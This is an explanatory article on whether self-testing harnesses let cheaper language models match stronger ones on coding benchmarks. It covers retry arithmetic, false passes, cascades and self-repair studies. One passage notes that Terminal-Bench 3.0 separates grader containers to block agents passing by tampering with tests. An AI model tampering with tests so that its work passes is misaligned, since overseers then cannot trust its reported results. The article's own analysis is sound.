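# Whether self-testing harnesses let cheaper language models match stronger ones on agentic coding tasks

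## What a self-testing harness is and what counts as matching a stronger model

A self-testing harness is software that makes an AI coding agent run the code it has just written, read any errors and revise the code before it submits it. Language models often write programs that look right but fail as soon as they run, and an automatic run can catch many of these failures in seconds.

An AI company's most capable model can cost many times as much as its cheapest. If a loop of testing and revising made up for a weaker model's mistakes, a buyer could get equally good software by letting the cheap model try for longer. Researchers have tested versions of this idea since 2023, and their results differ, partly because they have compared different things.

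### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model takes in and produces text in tokens, which are pieces about as long as a short word. Companies charge for its use by the token, with a higher price for output than for input. A model cannot open a file or run a command without a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and memory and determines when a run ends. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) counts prompts, control logic, retries and validators (automatic checks on the output) among the parts of a harness. Some authors call a harness a "scaffold". Böckeler's *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) repeats an existing formula, "Agent = Model + Harness". A coding agent is a language model working inside a harness on a body of code.

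Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the harness works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a shell command. If it requests a tool, the harness executes the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A run can include hundreds of tool calls and ends when the model replies without requesting one.

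Test results therefore reach the model as more text in the prompt. Each new query sends the whole history again, so a long test log makes every later step more expensive. Providers reduce this cost by caching, which reuses the computation for text they have already processed. OpenAI charges a tenth of its normal input price for cached text on its GPT-6 models.

A plain harness is a minimal one, usually just a command shell. The model can run tests in it but isn't required to. The best-known example is mini-SWE-agent, which gives models only a shell and which the maintainers of the SWE-bench coding benchmark use to compare models on equal terms. A self-testing harness ensures, through its instructions or its own code, that tests run and that failures go back to the model.

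### One run, from bug report to finish

Suppose a small library for splitting restaurant bills contains this function, which works in cents:

```python
def split_bill(total, people):
    share = total // people
    return [share] * people
```

The `//` operator divides and throws away the remainder. A user files a bug report: splitting $10.00 among three people loses a cent.

The agent reads the bug report, opens the file and reproduces the fault before changing anything. It calls `split_bill(1000, 3)`, and the shell prints `[333, 333, 333]`, which adds up to 999. The agent edits the function so that the first person also pays the remainder. The same call now returns `[334, 333, 333]`, which adds up to 1,000.

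Next the harness runs the tests that the library's maintainers wrote earlier. One test splits $10.01 three ways and requires that no two people pay amounts more than a cent apart. The old code passed because it charged everyone 333 cents. The new code returns `[335, 333, 333]`, and the test fails with a message that 335 and 333 differ by 2. The harness adds that message to the prompt, and the agent edits the code again to give each leftover cent to a different person. The code now returns `[334, 334, 333]`, every test passes, and the run stops.

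In a plain harness, this run could have ended after the first edit. The model had a shell and could have run the maintainers' tests, but it could also have checked only the one example in the report, seen the right total and stopped. The outcome also depended on the maintainers having written that particular test. If the agent had relied on a single test of its own, for $10.00 split three ways, the loop would have accepted the faulty first edit, which is called a false pass.

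### What the builder of a harness has to settle

Tests can come from three places. The repository (the project's stored code and history) usually has some already, but they cover old behaviour and seldom the newly reported bug. The user can write tests or spell out acceptance criteria, which takes human time. The agent can also write tests during the run, and these can cover the new behaviour, but if the model has misread the report, its tests will probably repeat the mistake.

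Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a team at OpenAI that used the last option extensively. Its agents wrote about a million lines of an internal product, including the tests, while the engineers turned user feedback into acceptance criteria and validated the outcomes. When given a bug report, an agent reproduces the fault, fixes it and checks the fix by operating the application. Lopopolo warns that this depends heavily on how the team built that repository and its tools.

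Böckeler divides checks into computational ones, such as tests and type checkers, and inferential ones, in which a model reviews the work. Computational checks take milliseconds to seconds and give reliable results. A model review is slower, costs more and can give a different result when repeated, but it can catch semantic errors that no existing test covers. A critic is a separate model call that checks the agent's work and returns its findings.

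A harness also needs a way to decide when the work is done. Codex CLI, as Bolin describes it, leaves this to the model, and the run ends when the model stops making tool calls. A stricter harness can keep the run going while a test still fails. Lopopolo's team instructed the agent to keep revising until all the reviewing agents were satisfied.

The last choice is a limit on rounds, time, tokens or money. Lopopolo reports single runs of more than six hours. The limit alone can change results substantially. OpenAI's playbook cites tests of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with scores still climbing at the top budget. Hacking differs from fixing bugs, but in both, success is easy to verify and an agent can make use of more attempts.

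### How benchmarks grade the result

Most of the evidence comes from two families of benchmarks. Both grade by running tests, much as the harness does in its own loop, but the grader and the harness use different tests.

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built coding tasks from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects and kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the human fix and kept a case only if at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the human fix changes about 33 lines.

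Many of those tasks were unfair. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of them for vague descriptions and for tests that would reject valid solutions. The resulting benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks, and researchers have used it more than the original. It still has flaws, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels it "Flawed".

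The agent receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix. When it finishes, the grader runs two groups of tests on the result. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the bug is gone. Pass-to-pass tests passed before and after the fix, so they check that nothing else broke. A solution counts only if it passes both groups. In the bill example, a fail-to-pass test would require the three shares of $10.00 to add up, and a pass-to-pass test would check the one-cent rule.

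These are hidden tests, which grade the final result but which the agent never sees. The agent can run the repository's older tests, but not the ones added with the human fix. So a loop can improve its score only to the extent that the tests it has agree with the hidden ones. The pass rate is the share of tasks, or of repeated runs of one task, whose result passes the hidden tests.

Terminal-Bench covers broader work in a command-line terminal, such as compiling code, training models, configuring systems and debugging. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task has a written instruction, a container (an isolated software environment for the agent), a test suite for grading and a reference solution. Version 2.0 had 89 tasks. From version 3.0 on, the Terminal-Bench team runs the agent and the grader in separate containers and copies across only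 the files the agent produced, which blocks many ways of passing by tampering with the tests.

A Terminal-Bench score means little without its version number. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* page dates version 2.1 to May 2026, version 3.0, with 74 new tasks, to July, and version 4.0, with 66, to August. GPT-5.6 Luna, then the cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, scored 75.7% on version 2.1 but 14.3% on version 3.0.

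### Four comparisons under one question

Of two models compared on a given date, the cheaper one has the lower price per token, and the stronger one has the higher pass rate when both run in the same plain harness. Whether the cheaper model with a self-testing loop matches the stronger one depends on which harness the stronger model uses.

The stronger model may have no way to run code. That was normal in 2023, when Jimenez and colleagues put the issue and some retrieved files into one prompt and asked for a patch. The best model in their first results, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. In their later results on SWE-bench Lite, an easier 300-task subset, Claude 3 Opus solved 4.33% under the same condition and GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67%. In OpenAI's 2024 announcement, GPT-4 solved 28.3% of Lite in an agent harness called CodeR, so the weaker model scored more than six times as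 high as Claude 3 Opus had from a single prompt. But CodeR differed from the single prompt in much more than testing, and few developers would now give a strong model a serious coding job without a shell.

A harder comparison is with the stronger model in a plain harness, where it has a shell and can run the tests. Current models often do so unprompted, so the loop's advantage shrinks to the difference between testing that the harness requires and testing that the model does anyway. If a cheaper model skips its checks more often than a stronger one, requiring them may help it more, but only experiments can show how much. To judge a claim that a cheaper model matches a stronger one, readers need to know how often the stronger model tested its work without being required to.

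Evaluators can also give the stronger model the same loop. OpenAI's playbook describes a comparison with the same tasks, scoring and budget as controlled, and recommends either one harness for every system or a fixed set chosen in advance. If the loop improves both models equally, the gap between them stays the same, and the cheaper model has matched the stronger one only when the stronger one lacks the loop. A wide gap can remain in a shared harness. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, three GPT-5.6 models ran inside Codex and could all run code, but Luna passed 14.3% of the tasks, the mid-range Terra 20.8% and the top model, Sol, 34.4%. The playbook cautions that a shared harness can understate the ability of a model that depends on a feature the harness lacks. Evaluators who instead give each system its best set-up should label the result a comparison of systems, not models.

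Finally, a comparison can give both models the same budget, with the cheaper model's savings going to more rounds, more attempts or a critic. This comparison matters most to someone paying the bill, and a cheaper model can outperform a stronger one on it even if it does worse when both get the same number of attempts.

### What it takes to call it a match

To show that a cheaper model matches a stronger one, a study must first state, before the experiment, how many points worse the cheaper model can be and still count as equal. Suppose this margin is 5 points, the cheaper model scores 78% and the stronger 80%, and each score has an error of 3 points either way. If the errors are independent, the error on the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 points in the cheaper model's favour to about 6 against it. An ordinary test would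 find no significant difference, but the match is still unproven because the true gap could exceed the margin.

The same model in the same harness can pass a task once and fail it the next time, so careful evaluators run each task several times to reduce the error. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* averages three attempts per task. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard uses five, and its margins of error are still 2 points or more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% ± 2.0 there in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and 80.4% ± 2.3 in Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference agent, so the two ranges overlap.

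Task difficulty also matters, because when most models solve most of a benchmark, stronger ones have little room to pull ahead. A cheaper model may then match a stronger one only because the tasks are easy. In the same harness, Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on version 3.0.

The other requirement is a measure of cost, which has to count the tokens used as well as the price per token. Terminal-Bench 4.0's maintainers report that Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark and the larger Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion, so Sonnet's price per token would have to be less than a third of Opus's to break even. Snorkel AI's table lists that Sonnet 5 run at 12.4% ± 3.1 for $9,600. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 11.2% ± 2.4 for $1,300 in the plain mini-SWE-agent harness. The pass rates are too close to separate, but the Sonnet run cost about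 seven times as much.

The better measure is cost per accepted result, which is total spending, including failed attempts and checking, divided by the number of results that pass. If a cheap model spends 10 cents on each of 100 tasks and solves 50, it costs 20 cents per accepted result. A strong model that spends $2 on each task and solves 80 costs $2.50 per accepted result. The cheap model is more than twelve times as economical, but it has not matched the strong one, because it leaves 50 tasks unsolved instead of 20, and someone has to find out which 50. A claim that one model matches another therefore needs to include both the cost per accepted result and the number of tasks solved.

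How much extra work a cheaper model can do before it costs as much as a stronger one depends on the gap between their prices. Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026) dates the release of two OpenAI models to September 22, 2026: GPT-6 Sol, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 and $0.50, a twentieth of Sol's price. GPT-6 Astra, the top of the range, cost $10 and $50, so for the price of one Astra run a buyer could have Luna process a hundred times as many tokens.

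These price ratios change over time. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 and $40, which lowers the ratio to 80. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% and left the price of GPT-5.6 Sol unchanged. This made the price ratio between the two about five times as large, though neither model had changed.

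## The arithmetic of retrying with tests

Suppose a cheaper model solves a coding task 30% of the time and a stronger model solves it 80% of the time. If the cheaper model can retry after every failure, and reliable tests show when it has succeeded, its chance of solving the task exceeds the stronger model's single-attempt rate within five tries. This is the simplest argument for a self-testing harness, but it rests on assumptions that real coding tasks break. It is fairly easy to calculate how much each broken assumption reduces the benefit of retrying.

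### Perfect tests

Call the chance that one attempt is correct p. All of n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is correct, known as the coverage, is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a probability p = 0.3 of being correct, coverage (the chance that at least one attempt is correct) is 83% after five attempts and 97% after ten. If the tests accept every correct solution and reject every wrong one, the loop stops at the first correct attempt, so its pass rate equals the coverage.

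The loop can also cost less than the stronger model. Suppose one attempt costs 1 unit with the cheaper model and 6 with the stronger one. A loop limited to five attempts often stops early and makes about 2.8 on average, so it solves 83% of tasks at an average cost of 2.8 units per task, compared with 80% at 6 units for the stronger model.

This formula assumes that attempts are independent, that every attempt at every task has the same chance of success, and that the tests always give the right result.

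### Tests that make mistakes

Let the tests accept a correct solution with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. Then b is the rate of false passes, and 1 − a is the rate of false alarms, in which the tests reject correct work. On any attempt, the model writes a correct solution that the tests accept with probability pa, and a wrong one that they accept with probability (1 − p)b. Otherwise the tests reject the attempt and the loop starts again from the same position. Of the results that the loop finally hands in, the correct share is therefore

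pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The share does not depend on the number of attempts, so a bigger budget cannot raise it. With p = 0.3 and a = 0.9, it is 66% if b = 0.2 and 95% if b = 0.02.

A limit on attempts lowers the result further, because the loop sometimes runs out of attempts before the tests accept anything. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that a limit of n attempts multiplies the share above by 1 − (1 − s)^n, where s = pa + (1 − p)b is the chance that the tests accept any one attempt. At b = 0.2, the loop gets 61% of tasks right after five attempts and is within half a point of its ceiling after ten. At b = 0.02, it gets 77% right after five and 92% after ten, so extra attempts help more when the tests are better.

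A success rate of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, and the tests multiply those odds by a/b. Matching the stronger model's 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, requires a/b to be at least 9.3. If the tests accept 90% of correct work (a = 0.9), they must accept less than about 10% of wrong work (b). Real tests can accept far more. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025), ten benchmark tests passed 51% to 60% of the wrong programs from two small models.

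Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) state in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a weak model cannot catch up with a strong one, however many times it retries, if its accepted attempts are correct less often than the strong model's single attempts. They checked this on short Python problems, using each benchmark's original tests to accept solutions and a much larger set of tests to establish which were correct. Several weaker models' accepted solutions were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts.

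The value of b also depends on which model wrote the code, so a builder who changes the model has to measure b again. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early small model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, probably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. This difference helps the cheaper model a little, but it writes so many more wrong programs that a larger share of its accepted work can still be wrong.

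The stronger model can use these tests too. At a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, unlimited retrying raises its success rate from 80% to 95% and the cheaper model's from 30% to 66%, which narrows the gap from 50 points to 29.

### Tasks the model never solves

A model that averages 30% on a benchmark might have a 30% chance of solving every task, or a 50% chance on 60% of tasks and no chance on the other 40%. Running each task once can't distinguish these cases. With perfect tests and ten attempts per task, the first model would solve 97% of tasks. The second would solve 58% after five attempts and can't exceed 60% with any number of retries.

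Measured results lie between these extremes, and some are close to the second. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. Ten tries would give 96% coverage if every problem were equally hard, but the model's per-problem rates give 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents keep extending their own code, and *GameLogicBench* (2026), a coding-agent benchmark that covers video game logic, ran each task several times. In the table, the figure for equal difficulty is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the pass rate of a single run and n is the number of runs.

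| Model | Benchmark | Pass rate, one run | Runs | Coverage if tasks were equally hard | Coverage found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Multi-step SWE | 17.8% | 4 | 54% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Multi-step SWE | 10.1% | 4 | 35% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | GameLogicBench | 45.4% | 3 | 84% | 62.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | GameLogicBench | 34.7% | 3 | 72% | 51.4% |

Gemini 4 Argon has a lower pass rate than the other model on Multi-step SWE but higher coverage. The difference is only about two tasks out of 69, so it may be chance. Still, a single-run score does not reliably predict how much a model will gain from retrying.

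*Continue or Restart?* (2026) measures the same thing with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when repeated runs of the same task nearly always have the same outcome and near 0 when the outcome doesn't depend on the task. For agents working on repository issues, it was 0.71 or higher in all four settings.

It is hard to tell whether a model can't solve a task or solves it only rarely. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs. But an agent that solves a task one time in ten would still fail all eight runs 43% of the time, and modified versions of the agent did later solve seven of the 83.

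Any attempt that the tests accept on an impossible task is wrong, and the chance of at least one false pass grows with each attempt. With b = 0.2, ten attempts produce a false pass on 89% of the impossible tasks, and with b = 0.02 on 18%. In Stroebl and colleagues' data, the models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, and false passes accumulated on the rest. If a false pass does four times as much harm as a correct result does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even ignoring the cost of computation.

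Errors in the tests also cluster, and this can help. Suppose the tests accept every wrong program on a fifth of the tasks and reject every wrong program on the rest. The average b is still 0.2, but with p = 0.3 on every task and unlimited attempts, the loop gets 86% of tasks right instead of 66%, because it never accepts a wrong program on four-fifths of them. In this example, the same average false-pass rate gives ceilings 20 points apart, so an evaluator needs the rate for each task.

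### Reading the failure

So far, the model has retried blindly, generating a new answer from the original request alone. A self-testing loop normally also shows the model its failed code and the test output. In the bill-splitting example, the failed test revealed the one-cent rule, which the bug report had left out. A model could break that rule on every blind retry, but reading the test output gives it a better chance on its next attempt.

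Each attempt then has its own probability of success, and coverage becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If reading the first failure raises p from 0.3 to 0.5 for all later attempts, coverage after five attempts is 96% instead of 83%. If it lowers p to 0.15 for those attempts, coverage is 63%.

Telling which of these has happened takes care, because success rates fall from one attempt to the next even when the model stays the same, as the easy tasks drop out first. For the model with no chance on 40% of tasks, blind retrying under perfect tests succeeds on 30% of first attempts, 21% of second attempts on the remaining tasks, 14% of third and 8% of fourth. As long as each task keeps a fixed p, this rate can never rise under blind retrying.

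The success rate did rise on the second try in *Escalate on Failure* (Hudes, 2026), which ran an open model on 225 programming exercises and returned the test output after each failure. In one run, the model solved 37.8% of the exercises on the first try, then 60.0%, 37.5% and 20.0% of those still unsolved on the next three. The rise on the second try is good evidence that the test output gave the model useful information. The later fall could be because the remaining exercises were harder, because the model had no new approaches to try, or both. The loop used the same tests that graded the exercises, so it had no false passes and its feedback was about as good as possible.

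After the first four tries, six more solved only 7 of the 27 exercises still open, and the run ended with 205 solved. When Hudes instead switched the same model to its slower reasoning mode after two to four failures, runs ended with 215 to 222 solved. The gain came from raising p again, which repeating quick attempts could not do.

The strongest evidence against feedback comes from smaller models. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters up to eight retries on short Python problems. Some retries were blind, while others showed the model its failed program with either a notice that it was wrong or the real test output. The smallest model solved 74.9% with blind retries and 68.8% with real output, and the notice did just as well as the output. In what Verma calls anchoring, models that saw their old program reproduced it almost unchanged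 in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% of blind retries. At 7 billion parameters, blind retrying and feedback were statistically tied, and across six configurations the disadvantage of feedback shrank as the model's first attempts improved.

Against a baseline with no retries, the same feedback loop would have appeared to add 12.2 points for the smallest model. Many reported gains from self-repair are measured against that baseline, so they include improvement that an extra attempt without feedback would have produced anyway.

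Other results are mixed. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), a study of programs that control robots, guided retries recovered 85.3% of 252 initial failures within five tries, compared with 68.3% for blind retries. But feedback from a different episode worked about as well as feedback on the actual failure, so most of the benefit of guidance probably came from general advice on the task. *REPOT* (2026) compared repairing a failed program, while keeping its sound part, with starting over on the same budget. Repair was 14.3 points better on Gemini, about level on Claude and worse on two GPT configurations.

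Because of anchoring, it might help to wipe the conversation after a few failures. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) proposes timing these resets by how quickly each model's debugging becomes less effective. Hudes tried starting a fresh conversation when switching to reasoning mode after four failures, and solved 222 and 219 exercises, compared with 215 to 217 with the old conversation kept. The difference is small, and identical runs varied by up to four exercises.

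Feedback can also be wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a harness first determine whether a failure comes from the code, the environment or the test itself. If retries are blind, a faulty test causes at worst a false alarm, but a model that reads the failure message may rewrite correct code to satisfy the test.

### Coverage and selection

A harness can also make several attempts side by side and choose one. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when this can succeed. In the paper's model, an agent reaches a solution through a series of decisions, proposing k possible actions at each one. Critics check every action m times, and the agent drops any that a critic rejects. A comparator, a model call that judges which of two actions is better, then votes r times on each pair of surviving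 actions. The agent takes the action that wins the most pairings.

Retrying succeeds only if a useful action is among the k sampled (coverage) and the agent recognises it (selection). If each sample has at least a chance α of being useful, k samples include a useful one with probability at least 1 − (1 − α)^k, so coverage rises with k. More samples alone do not improve selection. Suppose a model writes ten possible patches equally often, and nine are good and one is bad. The samples look the same whichever patch is bad, so even a million of them would not help the agent identify it. That requires information from another source, such as running the code, a type checker or a reviewer who knows the repository.

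However, the signal can be weak, because combining votes makes it more reliable. If a comparator prefers the better candidate 60% of the time, the majority of five independent votes is right 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

Repetition has no such effect on blind spots, the problems on which the model has no chance of proposing a useful action. Combining these results, Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that the chance of failing a task is at most

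L × [B + R(k) + k² · e^(−βm − 2rσ²)]

- L is the largest number of decisions the task can take. The errors add up, so a 1% risk at each of 20 decisions can amount to a 20% risk overall.
- B is the blind-spot floor, the probability that the model has no chance of proposing a useful action. Neither more samples nor better judging reduces it.
- R(k) is bad luck: the model could have proposed a useful action but did not do so in k tries. It shrinks towards zero as k grows, slowly if many problems are nearly impossible.
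- The last term is selection error. β is the chance that one critic call rejects a bad action, and σ is the comparator's edge over a coin toss (0.1 for the 60% comparator). Extra checks shrink this term exponentially. The factor k² is there because every pairing of a good and a bad action is a chance to go wrong.

The bound is loose, and far fewer votes can be enough in practice. With k = 8 and no critics, guaranteeing a selection error below 5% at one decision takes 359 votes per pair if σ = 0.1 and 23 if σ = 0.4. On SWE-bench Verified, eight attempts by GPT-5.4 nano included a correct patch for 79.0% of tasks, and the selector chose a correct patch for 76.4% of tasks.

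Tests act as a critic in this scheme. If they never reject good work and accept bad work with probability b, they supply β = 1 − b and σ = (1 − b)/2, so b = 0.2 gives a very strong signal. But the exponential gain requires independent checks, and running the same test suite twice gives the same result. Only new tests that miss different mistakes add information. Model reviewers also tend to miss the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data on MATH problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of right ones by 2.6%, which made the verdicts slightly less reliable.

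False alarms also limit the benefit of repeating critic calls. If each of m calls rejects good work with probability γ, the error bound for a single decision grows by mγ, so twenty calls with a 1% false-alarm rate can add up to 20 percentage points to the error rate.

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) measures the same failures separately in practice. With 500 candidates per task from a 7-billion-parameter model, at least one program was correct on about 80% of BigCodeBench tasks. The best possible selection rule using the model-written tests would have found a correct program on 61.7% of tasks, and CodeT, an existing rule, found one on 54.7%. Most of the loss came from tests on which correct and incorrect programs behaved alike, which a better selection rule cannot fix.

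On long tasks, a test of the finished software may not help an agent judge a half-finished edit. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that for some problems whose final answers are easy to check, no efficient critic can judge the intermediate steps unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

### Calling the stronger model after a rejection

Blind spots are a reason to bring in a different model. In a cascade, the cheaper model tries first, and the harness calls the stronger one only if the tests reject the result. The cheaper attempt costs c, and the stronger one costs C and succeeds with probability q. If s is again the chance that the tests accept the cheaper attempt, the average cost is c + (1 − s)C and the share of correct results is pa + (1 − s)q.

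Suppose c = 1, C = 6, p = 0.3, a = 0.9 and q = 0.8. The stronger model alone costs 6 per task and gets 80% of tasks right. If b = 0.2, the tests accept 41% of the cheaper model's attempts, so the cascade costs 1 + 0.59 × 6 = 4.54 and gets 0.27 + 0.59 × 0.8 = 74% right. That is about a quarter cheaper than the stronger model alone, but six percentage points less accurate. If the tests are better and b = 0.02, the cascade costs 5.30 and gets 84% right, so it is both cheaper and more accurate than the stronger model alone.

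Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) show in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* that the cascade saves money only when s exceeds c/C, which is one in six here. The cascade is correct more often than the stronger model when the cheaper model's accepted attempts are right more often than q, which again requires b to be under about 10%. The saving cannot exceed s, so at b = 0.02 even a free first model would cut the total cost by only 28%.

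These calculations assume that the stronger model does as well on rejected tasks as it does on average. It usually won't, because tasks that defeat the cheaper model tend to be hard for other models too. Elbakoury and colleagues construct a case in which the naive formula gives 80% and the true figure is 60%. The formula would also overstate the success rate of the cascade above if the cheaper model solved half of the easiest 60% of tasks and none of the rest, while the stronger model solved all of the easy tasks and half of the others. Their average success rates would still be 30% and 80%.

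| Policy | Average cost | Correct, all tasks equally hard | Correct, easy and hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model alone | 6.00 | 80% | 80% |
| Cascade, b = 0.2 | 4.54 | 74% | 70% |
| Cascade, b = 0.02 | 5.30 | 84% | 79% |

The cascade with good tests no longer beats the stronger model, but it comes close and costs 12% less. When all tasks are equally hard, giving the cheaper model three tries before escalating costs 4.43 and gets 90% right at b = 0.02. With easy and hard tasks, it costs 5.10 and gets 78% right, because the extra tries go mostly to tasks that the cheaper model cannot solve.

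The saving can also shrink because hard tasks tend to use more tokens. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a system, without a cascade, that sends the 2% of requests that are hard to a model 25 times as expensive. This cuts costs 16.9-fold if all requests are the same length, but only 1.46-fold if the hard ones use 100 times as many tokens.

Whether to accept a small loss of correctness depends on what a wrong result costs. In the equal-difficulty case with b = 0.2, the cascade saves 1.46 units per task but gets an additional 5.8% of tasks wrong, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong result costs less than about 25 cheap attempts. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) finds a crossover of this kind for real models. Sending queries straight to its large model beat its cascades once a mistake cost more than $0.10, provided delay was priced low. With a better first model, one cascade stayed ahead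 for most settings with errors priced as high as $10,000.

Cascades of more than two models rarely help further. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) evaluated cascades that escalate based on a confidence score instead of test results, with eight models and five benchmarks. Two-model cascades improved average accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 points over the best choice of a single model. Allowing a third or later model brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

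## Experiments on short programs, 2023 to 2025

Researchers first tested the loop on problems where the model writes a single function from a description. HumanEval has 164 of these problems, and MBPP has 974 crowdsourced basic Python problems with three tests each. Execution feedback was easy to supply because the programs run almost instantly and both benchmarks come with tests. The experiments differ mainly in how many of those tests the loop could use.

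### The first loops

In the spring of 2023, Shinn, Berman and colleagues had GPT-4 write its own tests from the problem description (*Reflexion*, 2023). The software dropped any tests that weren't valid code and kept up to six. When a program failed a test, GPT-4 wrote a short note on what had gone wrong and tried again with that note in the prompt. The benchmark's own tests graded only the final program.

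In Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023), a model writes tests for its own program and revises the program when they fail. This raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval from 80.1% to 91.0%, and on 40 hard LeetCode problems from 7.5% to 15.0%, or from three problems to six. On MBPP the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%, which Shinn and colleagues traced to the tests. Of the programs that passed GPT-4's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. Of the MBPP programs that failed those tests, 59% were correct. A much weaker open model, starchat-beta, solved 26% of HumanEval with or without Reflexion.

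A few weeks later, *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) described a loop that used the benchmarks' tests. After each attempt, the model could use the test results, explain its code line by line, and then revise it. Self-Debug allowed up to ten rounds, though most successful runs ended within three. On TransCoder, which asks for Python translations of 560 C++ functions, the model was given all ten tests for each function. On MBPP it was given only one of the three tests for each problem. Spider, a set of database queries, had no tests, so the model had to judge its own queries.

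The table gives pass rates for the first attempt and for the best feedback format the team tried, so it slightly overstates the benefit of the feedback loop.

| Model | TransCoder, first attempt | TransCoder, Self-Debug | MBPP, first attempt | MBPP, Self-Debug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 80.4% | 92.5% | 61.4% | 70.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.1% | 92.7% | 67.6% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4 | 77.3% | 90.4% | 72.8% | 80.6% |
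| StarCoder | 70.0% | 76.6% | 47.2% | 53.2% |

On Spider, where nothing external checked the answer, Codex gained 2.8 points and the other models about one point or less.

In an early test on MBPP, GPT-3.5 with the Self-Debug loop matched GPT-4 without it, scoring 74.2% against 72.8% for GPT-4's first attempts. The difference is seven problems out of 500, too few to put GPT-3.5 ahead. GPT-4 regained a clear lead when it also used the loop.

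### Charging repair for its extra attempts

These headline gains, too, are measured against a single attempt. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) asked whether the model would have done better by using the same budget to write more programs from scratch.

The baseline is pass@k, also called the coverage of k independent programs. The repair loop starts with several independent programs. If none passes, the model explains each failure and writes one or more repairs of each program. Initial programs and repairs both count towards the budget, so ten initial programs with one repair each are compared with 20 independent programs.

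On any one task, repairing a program is better than generating a new one only if the repaired program is more likely to pass. Both chances fall as tasks get harder, which is why Olausson and colleagues found it difficult to predict when repair would help.

"Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?" tested self-repair with Code Llama (a 13-billion-parameter open model), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on 300 tasks from APPS, a harder set that includes interview and competition problems. The best gains over pass@k, the baseline without repair, were 8% for GPT-4 on APPS, 10% for Code Llama on HumanEval, and 3% for GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, where it was already close to the maximum. These gains are relative, so 8% would lift a pass rate of 50% to 54%. On APPS, Code Llama and GPT-3.5 mostly matched or fell below their baselines, although GPT-3.5 gained up to 34% on the competition problems.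 At small budgets, the gains were tiny or absent.

The split between initial programs and repairs also mattered. With ten initial programs and one repair of each, GPT-4 on APPS did 1.05 times as well as it did with 20 fresh programs. With two initial programs and ten repairs of each, it did 0.97 times as well as it did with 22 fresh ones. A wider range of initial programs makes it more likely that one is close enough to fix.

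Counting programs still understates how many tokens repair uses, because the model also has to generate the explanations. When Olausson and colleagues counted all the generated tokens, the trends stayed the same. They also simulated a model that works on one program at a time and starts over after a set number of failed repairs. Repair helped somewhat less in that simulation, especially on problems the model already did well on. A coding agent in a harness works more like this than like a batch of parallel attempts.

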